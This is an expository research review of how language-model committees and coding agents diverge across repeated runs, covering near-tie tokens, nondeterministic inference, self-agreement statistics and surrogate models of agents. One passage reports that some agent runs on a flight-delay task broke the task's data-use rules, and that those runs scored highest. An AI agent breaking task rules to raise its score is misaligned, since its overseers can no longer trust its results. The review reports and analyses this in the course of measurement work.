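When several models read each other's messages, a changed token in one message can affect all of them. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) studied committees of five language-model agents that discuss a policy question for 20 rounds. The 12 scenarios cover immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance, and each has three options. In every round, each agent reads the scenario, a table of the committee's current positions and the 15 most recent arguments. It then writes its own argument and divides its preference among the three options.

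Let p_i(t) be the average preference of the five agents in run i after round t. With R runs, the average distance between two runs is

D(t) = (2/(R(R − 1))) × Σ ‖p_i(t) − p_j(t)‖,

where the sum covers every pair of runs. If one committee's average is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and another's is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), their distance is about 0.14. The largest possible distance is √2, or about 1.41, when two committees put all their preference on different options. Shimao and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the natural logarithm of D(t) over rounds 3 to 20. If D(t) grew exponentially, the slope of this line would be the growth rate per round.

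They ran the committees in two ways. In the deterministic setup, all five agents were copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, running on a single graphics chip with greedy decoding and every source of randomness fixed, so rerunning the same committee gave exactly the same discussion. The researchers then used 20 versions of each scenario, all with the same facts and options: the original, ten rewordings by an AI model, and nine that differed only in formatting.

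The discussions from the 20 versions of a scenario moved apart, and the slope was positive in nearly all scenarios. In one health scenario, this happened both among versions that differed only in formatting and among reworded versions. The final decision often changed too. Shimao and colleagues measure this with decision fragility, which is 1 minus the share of versions that lead to the most common decision. A fragility of 0.6 means that the most common decision appears in only 40% of the versions.

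The rewording caused some of this variation before any discussion, and deliberation tended to add to it. As a baseline, the researchers had the same agents judge each version once, independently. These decisions were often less fragile than those made after 20 rounds of deliberation, especially in the scenarios where deliberation gave the most fragile results.

In the second setup, Shimao and colleagues used models from commercial providers through their APIs, which let programs send requests to the models. They kept the wording fixed and repeated each discussion about 20 times at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always pick its top-scoring token. The runs still differed, since providers don't guarantee identical results for identical requests. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports the same problem for coding agents. In some committees, each agent had an assigned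 role, such as chairing the discussion or defending individual rights. The slopes below are for the health scenario.

| Committee | Slope per round | Time for the distance to double | Growth from round 3 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | about 31 rounds | 1.5-fold |
| One model, roles | 0.0541 | about 13 rounds | 2.5-fold |
| Several models, no roles | 0.0947 | about 7 rounds | 5.0-fold |
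| Several models, roles | 0.0519 | about 13 rounds | 2.4-fold |

The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the slope. In the first committee it was longer than the whole discussion, so the distance never doubled. Giving the agents roles raised the slope when they all used the same model and lowered it when they used different models, so more variety didn't always mean more instability. Removing the chair, who sums up the discussion, lowered the slope more than removing any other role.

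Shortening the agents' memory also lowered the slope. It fell in all four scenarios tested when agents saw only three earlier arguments instead of 15, and in both scenarios tested when they saw only one. This suggests that differences grow partly because agents keep reusing each other's arguments. But shorter memory didn't always remove the separation, and the agents could still see the scenario and the table of positions.

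### What a positive slope can and can't tell us

Shimao and colleagues interpret a positive slope as exponential separation, but other kinds of growth also produce a positive slope. Suppose a committee neither magnifies nor reduces old differences (λ = 0 in the forecasters' formula) and every round adds a new difference of the same size. If the new differences all point the same way, D(t) grows in proportion to t, and fitting a line to ln t over rounds 3 to 20 gives a slope of 0.10. If they point in random directions, D(t) grows in proportion to √t and the slope is 0.05.

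All four slopes in the table are below 0.10, and two are close to 0.05, so they could come from committees that accumulate new differences without amplifying any. The ranking is uncertain for the same reason. A committee with models from several providers may have a higher slope simply because some of those models vary more from run to run. Shimao and colleagues consider the API runs weaker evidence about how small differences grow, but stronger evidence that such committees are unreliable in practice.

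The deterministic setup is the better test of amplification because it removes the new random differences. But every agent rereads the scenario in every round, so a reworded scenario can push the discussion in the same direction 20 times, much as the disturbed prompt kept acting on the single model. Using the reworded scenario only in the first round and then returning to the original could separate amplification from this repeated pushing.

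A slope also doesn't measure how far apart the runs are. Suppose one committee's runs are 0.2 apart at round 3 and have a slope of 0.0221, while another's are 0.02 apart and have a slope of 0.0947. By round 20 the distances are 0.29 and 0.10, so the committee with the higher slope has been more predictable throughout. Distance also has an upper limit, so runs that have already spread out by round 3 can have a slope near zero. A low slope may therefore mean either that a committee is stable or that its runs separated early.

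### Near ties between two tokens

A small disturbance can change a greedy choice only if the top two tokens have almost the same score. The difference between their scores is called the margin. At a margin of 0.02, the top token is only about 2% more probable than the runner-up, and a tiny change can reverse their order. At a margin of 5, the top token is about 148 times as probable, and the same change doesn't affect the choice.

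Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, tested this directly in a similar deterministic committee. They replayed a discussion exactly, stopped at a chosen token and shifted the model's internal state h in a late layer by

Δh = ε‖h‖v,

where v is a direction of length 1 and ε sets the size of the shift relative to the state itself. Then they let the model continue and checked whether its text changed within the next ten tokens. They did this at ten tokens with low margins and five with high margins, using many directions and eight values of ε.

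| Size of the shift, relative to the state | Text changed, low margin | Text changed, high margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 640 | 0 of 320 |
| 0.1% to 10% | 142 of 3,200 (4.4%) | 0 of 1,600 |
| 30% | 128 of 640 (20%) | 0 of 320 |
| 100% | 334 of 640 (52%) | 0 of 320 |

In total, the text changed in 604 of 5,120 tests at low margins and in none of 2,560 at high margins. More than half of the changes came from the largest shift, which is as long as the state and far larger than any rounding error, but the contrast remains without the large shifts. It also appeared in tests with other scenarios, with a smaller model, and with content tokens rather than punctuation, although a few high-margin tokens changed in some of these tests.

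Shimao and Khern-am-nuai also calculated which direction of shift would reduce the margin fastest. Shifts in that direction changed the text in 43.3% of tests, compared with 2.5% for shifts in the opposite direction. We would expect this difference if near ties are the cause, since a shift towards the tie should have much more effect than a shift of the same size away from it.

The researchers followed 15 of the changed texts through the rest of the discussion. All 15 transcripts stayed different from the original, but in only four did the committee's preferences or decision change afterward. Three discussions ended with a different final decision. Because these cases were selected, they can't be used to estimate how often a changed token changes a decision in ordinary use. The researchers also didn't compare the committee with a single agent, which may be just as sensitive.

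A near tie between two words is also a poor guide to which changes matter. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, give an example from a puzzle about football players who swap positions. At one point, the model began a sentence with "At" (25% probability) when "After" was almost as likely (22%), but both words led to the same answer. Elsewhere, the model wrote that a player was now "left" midfielder (77%) when the correct word, "right", had only 22%, and that choice decided the answer.

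Wen and colleagues found such places by adding a little noise to the embeddings of the preceding text and checking which tokens' probabilities changed. Most barely changed, but "Left" fell from 77% to 70%. That drop wasn't enough to change a greedy choice, but it was enough to mark the word as uncertain. Measured by the time of first divergence, agreement would have ended at the switch from "At" to "After", even though the switch made no difference to the answer.

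### How much a better surrogate would gain

A surrogate's error in predicting token scores acts much like a disturbance, so we can estimate how the horizon depends on it. Suppose that the surrogate's error changes the margin by an amount δ at every step, and that small margins are evenly spread with density ρ, so that a share ρδ of tokens have a margin below δ. A choice changes if its margin is below δ and the error favours the runner-up, which we assume happens half the time. The chance of a wrong token is then ρδ/2 per step, and half of all runs have diverged after about

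(2 ln 2)/(ρδ) steps.

With ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this is about 1,390 tokens. Halving the error doubles it to about 2,770. In the forecasters' example of exponential growth, halving the error added only about 7 steps. Whether a surrogate of a language model is worth improving may therefore depend on which of these two descriptions fits language models better.

Measuring the time of first divergence for disturbances of very different sizes could settle the question, but the experiments so far don't. Jaca and colleagues' main tests covered only a twofold range of sizes, because rounding errors and the first token limited which sizes they could use. They also observed that the difference can shrink while the tokens still match, which is evidence against steady exponential growth, but it comes from one small model.

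The estimate also breaks down for extremely small disturbances. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, changed the input of two larger models in steps so small that rounding errors dominated. Most steps had no effect on the final hidden state, while a few made it jump. They also constructed a near tie between two tokens and mapped which one won after shifts of up to 0.00000001 in different directions. About 16% of neighbouring points on the map had different winners, in a speckled pattern with no clear border. So even at a near tie, the direction of a very small shift may not predict which token wins.

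### Which exponent is still missing

Researchers have measured positive Lyapunov exponents in language models, but only after changing how the models generate text. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, removed the discrete choice. Instead of picking one token, the model feeds back the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

next input = Σ (probability of token) × (embedding of token).

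The prompt stays fixed and each new average replaces the previous one, so the model's input never gets longer. This turns the model into a continuous system of the kind the exponent was designed for. Jones studied models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They either settled into repeating text or behaved chaotically, depending on the temperature and on a constant push that Jones added inside the network.

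In the chaotic cases, small differences grew at about the rate given by the exponent. A typical exponent in one set of runs was 0.30 per step. At that rate, a difference doubles in about 2.3 steps and grows a hundred-million-fold in about 61. In one test, Jones ran each case twice, changing only how the computer grouped the calculations, which affects rounding. The two runs separated clearly in 190 of 192 chaotic cases and stayed together in 182 of 192 repeating cases.

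Competition between tokens also matters here, but its effect is gradual. With two tokens, a temperature of 1 and a margin m, the top token has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and a small change in the margin changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. This factor is 0.25 at an exact tie and about 0.007 at a margin of 5, so the average embedding responds about 38 times as strongly at the tie. In ordinary greedy decoding, the same small change either leaves the token unchanged or switches it to another one. Jones states that the continuous loop is a different system from ordinary generation, so its exponents don't apply to ordinary generation.

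Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, reviews about 200 papers and separates three processes that researchers could describe with Lyapunov exponents: the passage of a signal through a model's layers, training, and the generation of text. Farid writes that the finite-time exponent of generation, which is the growth rate of an early error over the next K tokens, "has not been measured for language models". One of the review's open problems is to find the full set of exponents, which would show how many directions expand along a forward pass through the layers and along a generation.

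The review lists the divergence of nearby generations as measured, citing Jaca and colleagues and Jones. Researchers can observe two runs separating without having a reliable estimate of the rate. Jaca and colleagues describe their results as "hallmark signatures of chaos", but they also say that discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate of the largest exponent, and they conclude only that chaos is possible. Shimao and colleagues say that their slopes are practical measures of instability and don't prove chaos.

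A measured exponent might still miss the disturbances that matter most for a surrogate, because it describes only infinitely small ones. An infinitely small disturbance changes a greedy choice only if two tokens are exactly tied. Two runs could therefore have an exponent of zero or below and still separate after any disturbance large enough to reverse a near tie.

The exponent would not show whether the outcome changes, either. Jones also had Qwen2.5-7B solve school-level maths problems twice using ordinary greedy decoding, with the calculations grouped differently each time, and only 2.3% of the final answers changed. Many different solutions can lead to the one correct answer to a maths problem, whereas the committees had to choose among three defensible policies, and small differences in wording often changed their decision.

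## The same coding agent run ten times on the same task

The experiments in the previous section mostly started runs from slightly different inputs. We can also run an agent several times on the same task with identical inputs and treat the runs as an ensemble. The agent's self-agreement is how closely these runs match.

For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (February 2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub. The agent edits the code, and automated tests check whether it fixed the problem. The models were Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding) and the larger Devstral-2.

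Each model ran with two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and return the results. These were nano-agent, the researchers' own minimal scaffold, and R2E-Gym, which has more features. Each combination ran at the model's recommended temperature (0.6, 1.0 and 0.2 for the three models, respectively) and at temperature 0. With ten runs of each of the 500 tasks, this makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 500 × 10 = 60,000 runs.

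### Why temperature 0 doesn't give identical runs

Temperature 0 removes the random choice of tokens, but computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰, which comes out as 0 on an ordinary computer because the 0.1 is rounded away when it is added to such a large number. The same computer gives 0.1 for 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰).

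Thinking Machines Lab argues that the main cause of this variation is that servers process requests from many users together, in batches. The graphics chip splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so a request's token scores depend slightly on how busy the server is. At a near tie between two tokens, this can change which one the model picks. Another common explanation is that the chip's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab points out that a model's calculations normally give identical results if the server repeats them on exactly the same requests.

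*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested one prompt on Qwen3-8B, set to always pick the most likely token. In a batch of eight copies of the prompt, the output first differed from the single-copy output at token 58. In batches of 32 and 128, it matched the single-copy output. The test shows that batch size can change the text, but a single prompt can't show how often this happens.

These differences can be avoided, but doing so slows the model down. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that 32-bit arithmetic, which is more precise but slower than the usual 16-bit kind, almost removed them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a server that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, which made it about 34% slower on average. Even then, an agent's tools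 can behave differently from run to run, for example because of timing.

### When the runs part

Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs and recorded the first token that differed. Among pairs that diverged, the median position for DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent was token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. The corresponding medians for Qwen3-32B on the same scaffold were token 9 and token 32. So when one run of an agent is used to predict the exact text of its next run, the faithfulness horizon can be as short as five tokens.

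One pair of Qwen3-32B runs at temperature 0 had opposite outcomes. The task was to change Paginator, a part of the web framework Django that splits long lists into pages, so that programs could loop over the pages directly. The first 93 tokens of reasoning were identical in both runs. At token 94, one continued with a plan to "search" for the Paginator class and the other to "check" the Django source code. The first run searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, studied the code more carefully and solved the task.

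The researchers attribute the different outcomes to that change in wording. This is plausible, but the two runs also differed at many later tokens, any of which could have determined the outcome. To measure the effect of token 94, one would have to restart the agent many times from each wording and compare the success rates.

Exact text is a very strict measure, so *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) compared actions instead. Each agent answered each question ten times at temperature 0.7, using three tools and taking about five steps. For Llama 3.1 70B, pairs of runs agreed 38% of the time at step 1, 27% at step 2 and 13% at step 3. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreement at step 2 was still 74%. In a smaller test at temperature 0, with 20 questions and five runs each, Claude and Gemini 3 Pro took the same sequence of actions every time, while Llama averaged 2.3 different sequences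 per question. So temperature 0 can make some agents repeat their actions on short tasks.

### What stays the same

The share of the 500 tasks that an agent solved changed little from run to run. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over ten runs.

| Model and scaffold | Solved at recommended temperature | Solved at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
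| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

Bjarnason and colleagues see these deviations as a problem because researchers often announce improvements of two or three points after a single run. But an uncertainty of one or two points is small for someone who wants to predict an agent's success rate, which stays fairly stable even though the individual runs diverge almost at once.

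Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the deviations, and it made DeepSWE-preview perform much worse. Someone who does this to make an agent easier to copy may therefore end up copying an agent that behaves differently from the original. Changing the scaffold can matter even more, as it did for Devstral-2.

### How often two runs have the same outcome

For whole tasks, an agent's self-agreement is the share on which two runs both succeed or both fail. We can calculate it from two common measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent solved a task in c of m runs, the estimates for that task are

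pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a. With five successes in ten runs, pass@2 is 78% and pass^2 is 22%. Benchmarks report the average over all tasks.

Suppose that an agent solves a task with probability p. Two runs both succeed with probability p² and both fail with probability (1 − p)², so they agree with probability 1 − 2(p − p²). Averaged over tasks, p becomes pass@1 and p² becomes pass^2, which gives

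self-agreement = 1 − 2(pass@1 − pass^2).

Bjarnason and colleagues report pass^5 for two of their agents at the recommended temperature. Pass^5 can't be higher than pass^2, because five successful runs include two successful runs. For DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym, pass@1 is 34.4% and pass^5 is 15.5%, so self-agreement is at least 62%. For Devstral-2 on nano-agent, the figures are 63.5% and 49.1%, so self-agreement is at least 71%.

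These limits are loose. We could match DeepSWE-preview's outcome 65.6% of the time just by always predicting failure. The reported values of pass@5, which are 52.9% and 76.2%, allow a better estimate. If x = p(1 − p), five runs of a task fail to all agree with probability

1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵ = 5x(1 − x).

If an agent solves a task with probability p and its runs are independent, two runs disagree with probability 2x, where x = p(1 − p), and five runs don't all agree with probability 5x(1 − x). Since x is at most 0.25, the first probability is between 40% and 53% of the second. Averaged over tasks, the second is pass@5 − pass^5, which is 37.4% for DeepSWE-preview. Two of its runs therefore agree on about 80% to 85% of tasks. For Devstral-2, the range is 86% to 89%.

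The same numbers explain why the benchmark scores are so stable. If two runs disagree on a share D of N tasks, and chance acts on each task separately, the standard deviation of the score is

√(D/(2N)).

For DeepSWE-preview this gives 1.2 to 1.4 points, and the measured value is 1.5. For Devstral-2 it gives 1.0 to 1.2, and the measured value is 1.1. Some 75 to 100 of the 500 tasks change outcome between two runs of DeepSWE-preview, but about as many change from failure to success as the reverse, so the changes mostly cancel.

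*AgentLens* (2026) found a similar pattern in five identical runs of an agent based on the model GLM-5.1. The overall score had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100, yet 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines outcome consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. It is 0 for an agent that succeeds half the time on every task and 1 for an agent whose outcome on each task never varies. Self-agreement is (1 + outcome consistency)/2, so a consistency of 0.6 means that two runs agree 80% of the time. Estimates from few runs are too high on average, and an agent with a true consistency of 0 would score about 0.2 on average from five runs per task. The paper also measures how similar two runs are in the frequency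 of each type of action and, separately, in the order of actions. These measures correspond to the statistics and the path, respectively.

### Scoring a surrogate against the agent itself

The agent's self-agreement is the natural upper limit on the score of a surrogate meant to behave like it. However, a surrogate that always predicts the more likely result can score somewhat higher, as in the earlier example of two actions.

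This advantage has a limit. The best possible guess about a task is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. That probability is never less than p(1 − p), which is half the chance that two runs disagree. If two runs of DeepSWE-preview disagree on at least 15% of tasks, even a perfect forecaster who sees only the task will be wrong at least 7.5% of the time. A forecaster who also sees the start of a run might do better, because some of the chance events will already have happened.

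We can use the ceiling to make a kind of skill score:

(surrogate's agreement − baseline)/(self-agreement − baseline).

Suppose a surrogate correctly predicts 78% of an agent's outcomes. For DeepSWE-preview, with a baseline of 65.6% and a self-agreement of about 82%, the surrogate has achieved 76% of the possible gain over the baseline. For Devstral-2, with a baseline of 63.5% and a self-agreement of about 87%, it has achieved only 62%. If we didn't use self-agreement as the ceiling, we would blame both surrogates for errors caused by the agent's own randomness.

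Checking whether a surrogate has the right success rate also takes several runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that if scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs, reliably detecting a two-point difference between two agents takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark for each agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. Comparing an agent with its surrogate takes as many runs if the surrogate's score varies as much.

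### Tasks with many decision points

*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 office tasks in 23 real web applications, such as accounting and customer-management software. Most tasks took more than 100 steps and involved several applications. The researchers restored the applications to the same state before each run and gave points for each part of a task the agent completed.

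Three runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one personnel task earned 0, 6 and 19 of 28 points. On an expense claim task, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 every time, so a simplified model of it could have predicted its score exactly on this task.

Shi and colleagues report that variation was largest on complex tasks with several applications and smallest on simple tasks with one. They attribute this to "bifurcation points", which are decisions such as which application to open first or whether to retry a failed step. A bad choice can use up so many steps that the agent has too few left to recover. They support this explanation with individual cases and don't measure how much each decision contributes. If the explanation is right, a surrogate of such an agent needs to be most accurate at a few decisions, and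 its average accuracy over all steps could be misleading.

### Summarised histories, longer tasks and newer models

Both scaffolds in the 60,000 runs kept the whole conversation in context. Many agents in everyday use instead rely on context compaction, which replaces older messages with a summary when the conversation gets too long. Bjarnason and colleagues left compaction and longer tasks to later research.

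In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran agents twice on each of 168 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web applications. Without compaction, an agent based on MiniMax-M3 solved 94.0% of tasks at least once (pass@2) and 77.4% both times (pass^2), so its two runs either both succeeded or both failed on 83.4% of tasks. With a standard compaction prompt, it solved 83.3% at least once and 59.5% both times, and agreement between runs fell to 76.2%.

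Some of this drop may be chance, and some follows from the lower success rate, because when an agent solves nearly every task, its runs can differ on only a few. Compaction doesn't always reduce agreement. With a prompt the researchers had optimised, runs of another model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, agreed on 89.3% of tasks, compared with 82.1% without compaction.

The researchers also tested how compaction changes the agent's next action. They sampled 24 actions from the same point in a run under different versions of the history and compared their frequencies with those under the full history. Summarising the recent messages moved about 23% of the probability to different actions, while summarising only older messages moved 15%. Summarising can also add randomness. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) had models summarise the same text ten times and found that the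 summaries varied in length and content, especially for longer texts.

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten models three times each on 396 tasks. The average success rate fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52.1% on those that take at least two hours. They also report that variance rises on long tasks for the best models, but this is the variance of success rates between tasks, which can rise even if every run of a given task has the same outcome.

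The success rate alone still gives a lower limit on self-agreement. If an agent solves a share s of tasks, its self-agreement is at least 1 − 2s(1 − s). For MiniMax M2.5, this limit falls from 89% on the shorter half of the tasks to 72% on the longer half. For the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, it rises from 70% to 91% because that model fails almost all the long tasks. Longer tasks can therefore make a weak agent's outcome easier to predict.

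Two further studies let us compare outcomes across newer models. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) ran three agents twice on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two sets of first attempts at web-development tasks, all at temperature 0.

| Model and tasks | Two runs with the same outcome |
|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 80% to 85% |
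| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | 86% to 89% |
| DeepSeek-V3, SWE-bench Pro | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SWE-bench Pro | 80% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, SWE-bench Pro | 88% |
| M2.7, web development | 88% |
| GLM-5, web development | 87% |
| MiniMax-M3, AppWorld, no compaction | 83% |
| MiniMax-M3, AppWorld, standard compaction | 76% |

The figures are fairly similar, but they come from tasks of different difficulty, so they don't rank the models by consistency.

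*EvoWeb* (2026) ran some of the strongest models of 2026 on a whole web-development benchmark three times, using a scaffold with compaction. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of the overall score was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Opus 4.8. The overall score was stable, as with the older agents, but these deviations don't show how often the result of a single task changed.

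A single task may need far more repeats. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six combinations of scaffold and model 52 times. The quality of the result typically varied more between identical runs than between the averages of the six combinations. Comparisons based on three runs of each combination put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

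Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on the use of data, including the seven that scored highest. If every run has the same 3.2% chance of breaking the rules, ten runs will contain no violation about 72% of the time. A surrogate built from those ten runs could match the agent's usual behaviour well without showing that the agent sometimes breaks the rules.

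## Language models that imitate players with known rules

A coding agent's behavior varies by chance from run to run, so it can be hard to tell a surrogate's error from ordinary variation in the agent. This problem disappears if the agent follows a fixed rule that the experimenter knows, because every imitated action is then either right or wrong, even after the imitation has diverged from the original run. In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested language models as surrogates for simple programs that play rock-paper-scissors.

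### The players and the task

Sixteen of the programs, called statistical players, ignore the opponent and draw each move from fixed probabilities, such as 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. The others, called Markov players, choose their moves based on recent rounds. The main experiment used three Markov players. Copy-Last repeats the opponent's previous move, Win-Last plays the move that would have beaten it, and Lose-Last plays the move that would have lost to it.

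Each of 120 games paired a Markov player with a statistical one. A language model received descriptions of all 19 possible players and a record of 1,000 rounds between two unnamed players. In a single answer, it had to identify both players and write their moves for the next 1,000 rounds. The models were GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, both at low reasoning effort, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in two modes: DeepSeek Reasoner, which reasons at length before answering, and DeepSeek Chat, which doesn't.

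Wang and colleagues scored the continuations in windows of 100 rounds. Rule overlap is the share of rounds in which the imitated Markov player makes the move its true rule requires, given the moves the model has just generated. For example, if the model generates rock as the opponent's move, Copy-Last must play rock next, even if the real opponent would have played something else. This is the same free-running test used for the decision trees.

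Strict match counts a window only if every move in it obeys the rule, and cumulative strict match tracks whether this continues through the run. A run with one wrong move in each window has an overlap of 99% and a strict match of zero. The researchers also compared how often each move appeared with how often it should have.

### A one-step score that predicts collapse

In a separate teacher-forced test, the models received the true history and predicted only the next move.

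| Model | Next move right, all games | Next move right when the model had named the player correctly | Both players named correctly in the free-running task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 93.3% | 97.2% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 89.5% | 56% |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.2% | 70.0% | 26% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 52.5% | 66.7% | 18% |

If DeepSeek Reasoner had an independent 6.7% chance of error in every round, about 3% of its runs would be error-free after 50 rounds, and about 0.1% after the first 100-round window. The other models would have almost no error-free runs.

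The measured curves look very different. Cumulative strict match declines mildly in the early rounds and then levels off for the stronger models, and is mostly flat from the start for the weaker ones. In some cases, strict match equalled or exceeded the share of games in which the model had named both players correctly, and even the lowest of those shares was 18%.

### Errors concentrated in some of the runs

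The likely reason is that most of the errors occur in only some of the runs. Suppose a model follows the rule without error in 90% of games and guesses at random in the other 10%. Its one-step accuracy would be 0.9 + 0.1 × 1/3, or 93.3%, the same as DeepSeek Reasoner's score. But 90% of its runs would have no errors, however long they were.

This example is slightly too simple. A run of random guesses fails within a few rounds, so the curve would be flat by the end of the first window. The curve declines over several windows only if some runs err rarely. The right-hand column below assumes that 70% of runs never err, 20% err in 0.5% of rounds, and 10% consist of random guesses.

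| Round | Flawless so far, same 6.7% error rate in every run | Flawless so far, uneven error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| 50 | 3.2% | 85.6% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| 300 | practically none | 74.4% |
| 1,000 | practically none | 70.1% |

In this example, the error rate among the surviving runs falls over time because the error-prone runs drop out, even though no individual run improves.

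The teacher-forced scores don't distinguish between the two columns. They equal 112, 99, 65 and 63 out of 120, which suggests that the researchers tested one move per game. Such a score is the share of games in which the model got one move right, so a small risk of error in every round would produce the same score as complete failure in a few games.

Other results in the study support the uneven version. Models followed the rule better in games where they had named the player correctly, especially as measured by strict match. This makes sense if a model's reading of the history largely determines how the whole run goes. With a harder set of rules, strict match again settled after the first few windows. Wang and colleagues conclude that many failures come from the model's initial understanding of the rule rather than a gradual collapse.

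But the runs don't divide neatly into perfect and hopeless ones. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek Chat got only about two thirds of next moves right even when they had named the player correctly. Counting the misses in each run would test more directly whether errors are concentrated in some runs. If every run had the same 6.7% error rate, nearly every run of 1,000 rounds would have between 45 and 90 misses. If the rates were uneven, many runs would have none and some would have hundreds.

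### What a flattening curve can't tell us

Researchers have had the same problem with curves that show how an AI agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute that the task would take a person. The success rate would then halve each time the task length grew by a fixed amount. Later fits gave flatter curves, and Ord concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on.

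Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a large family of flattening curves can arise even if the risk within every task is constant or rising, as long as the tasks differ enough in difficulty. A flattening curve therefore doesn't by itself show that risk falls within a task.

Repeated runs can help separate these explanations. If a game has a constant error rate z, one run stays flawless for t rounds with probability e^(−zt). Two independent runs both do so with probability

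e^(−zt) × e^(−zt) = e^(−2zt),

which is also the chance that one run stays flawless for 2t rounds. So if every game had a constant error rate, the share of games in which both of two runs were flawless at round 500 would equal the share of single runs that were flawless at round 1,000. A lower share would mean either that the error rate falls during a run or that a model can understand a history in one run and misread it in the next.

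There is some evidence of this kind for real tasks. Zhao cites an analysis of data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the outcomes had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%.

Uneven error rates can only flatten a curve, so they don't explain every case. Khanal and colleagues found that Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the plain formula predicts 0.758⁴, or 33.0%, and any mixture of constant rates predicts at least that much. The model solved 22.2% of them, so either its error rate rose during the longer tasks or those tasks were harder throughout. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that nine models declined close to the way the plain formula predicts, and that the steepness depended on the kind of task.

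A longer task can also make its first steps harder. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B chains of simple arithmetic that were 24 or 48 steps long and shared the same first 24 steps. The model got all 24 shared steps right in 697 of 800 runs with the shorter chains, but in only 573 of 800 with the longer ones. Most of the difference seemed to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and little from the number of steps requested.

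This complicates any comparison between the two tests in the rock-paper-scissors games, because a model is asked for a single move in teacher forcing and for 1,000 rounds in free running. If it does worse in free running, the number of rounds requested may be part of the reason, along with its own earlier mistakes.

### Right frequencies, wrong rule

A simulated player can make each move about as often as the real one and still follow the wrong rule. To compare frequencies, Wang and colleagues used the total variation distance,

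½ × Σ |target share − simulated share|,

where the sum covers rock, paper and scissors. Among 282 strategies that the models had recovered wrongly, 41.8% were still within 0.02 of the target frequencies, and 62.1% were within 0.10.

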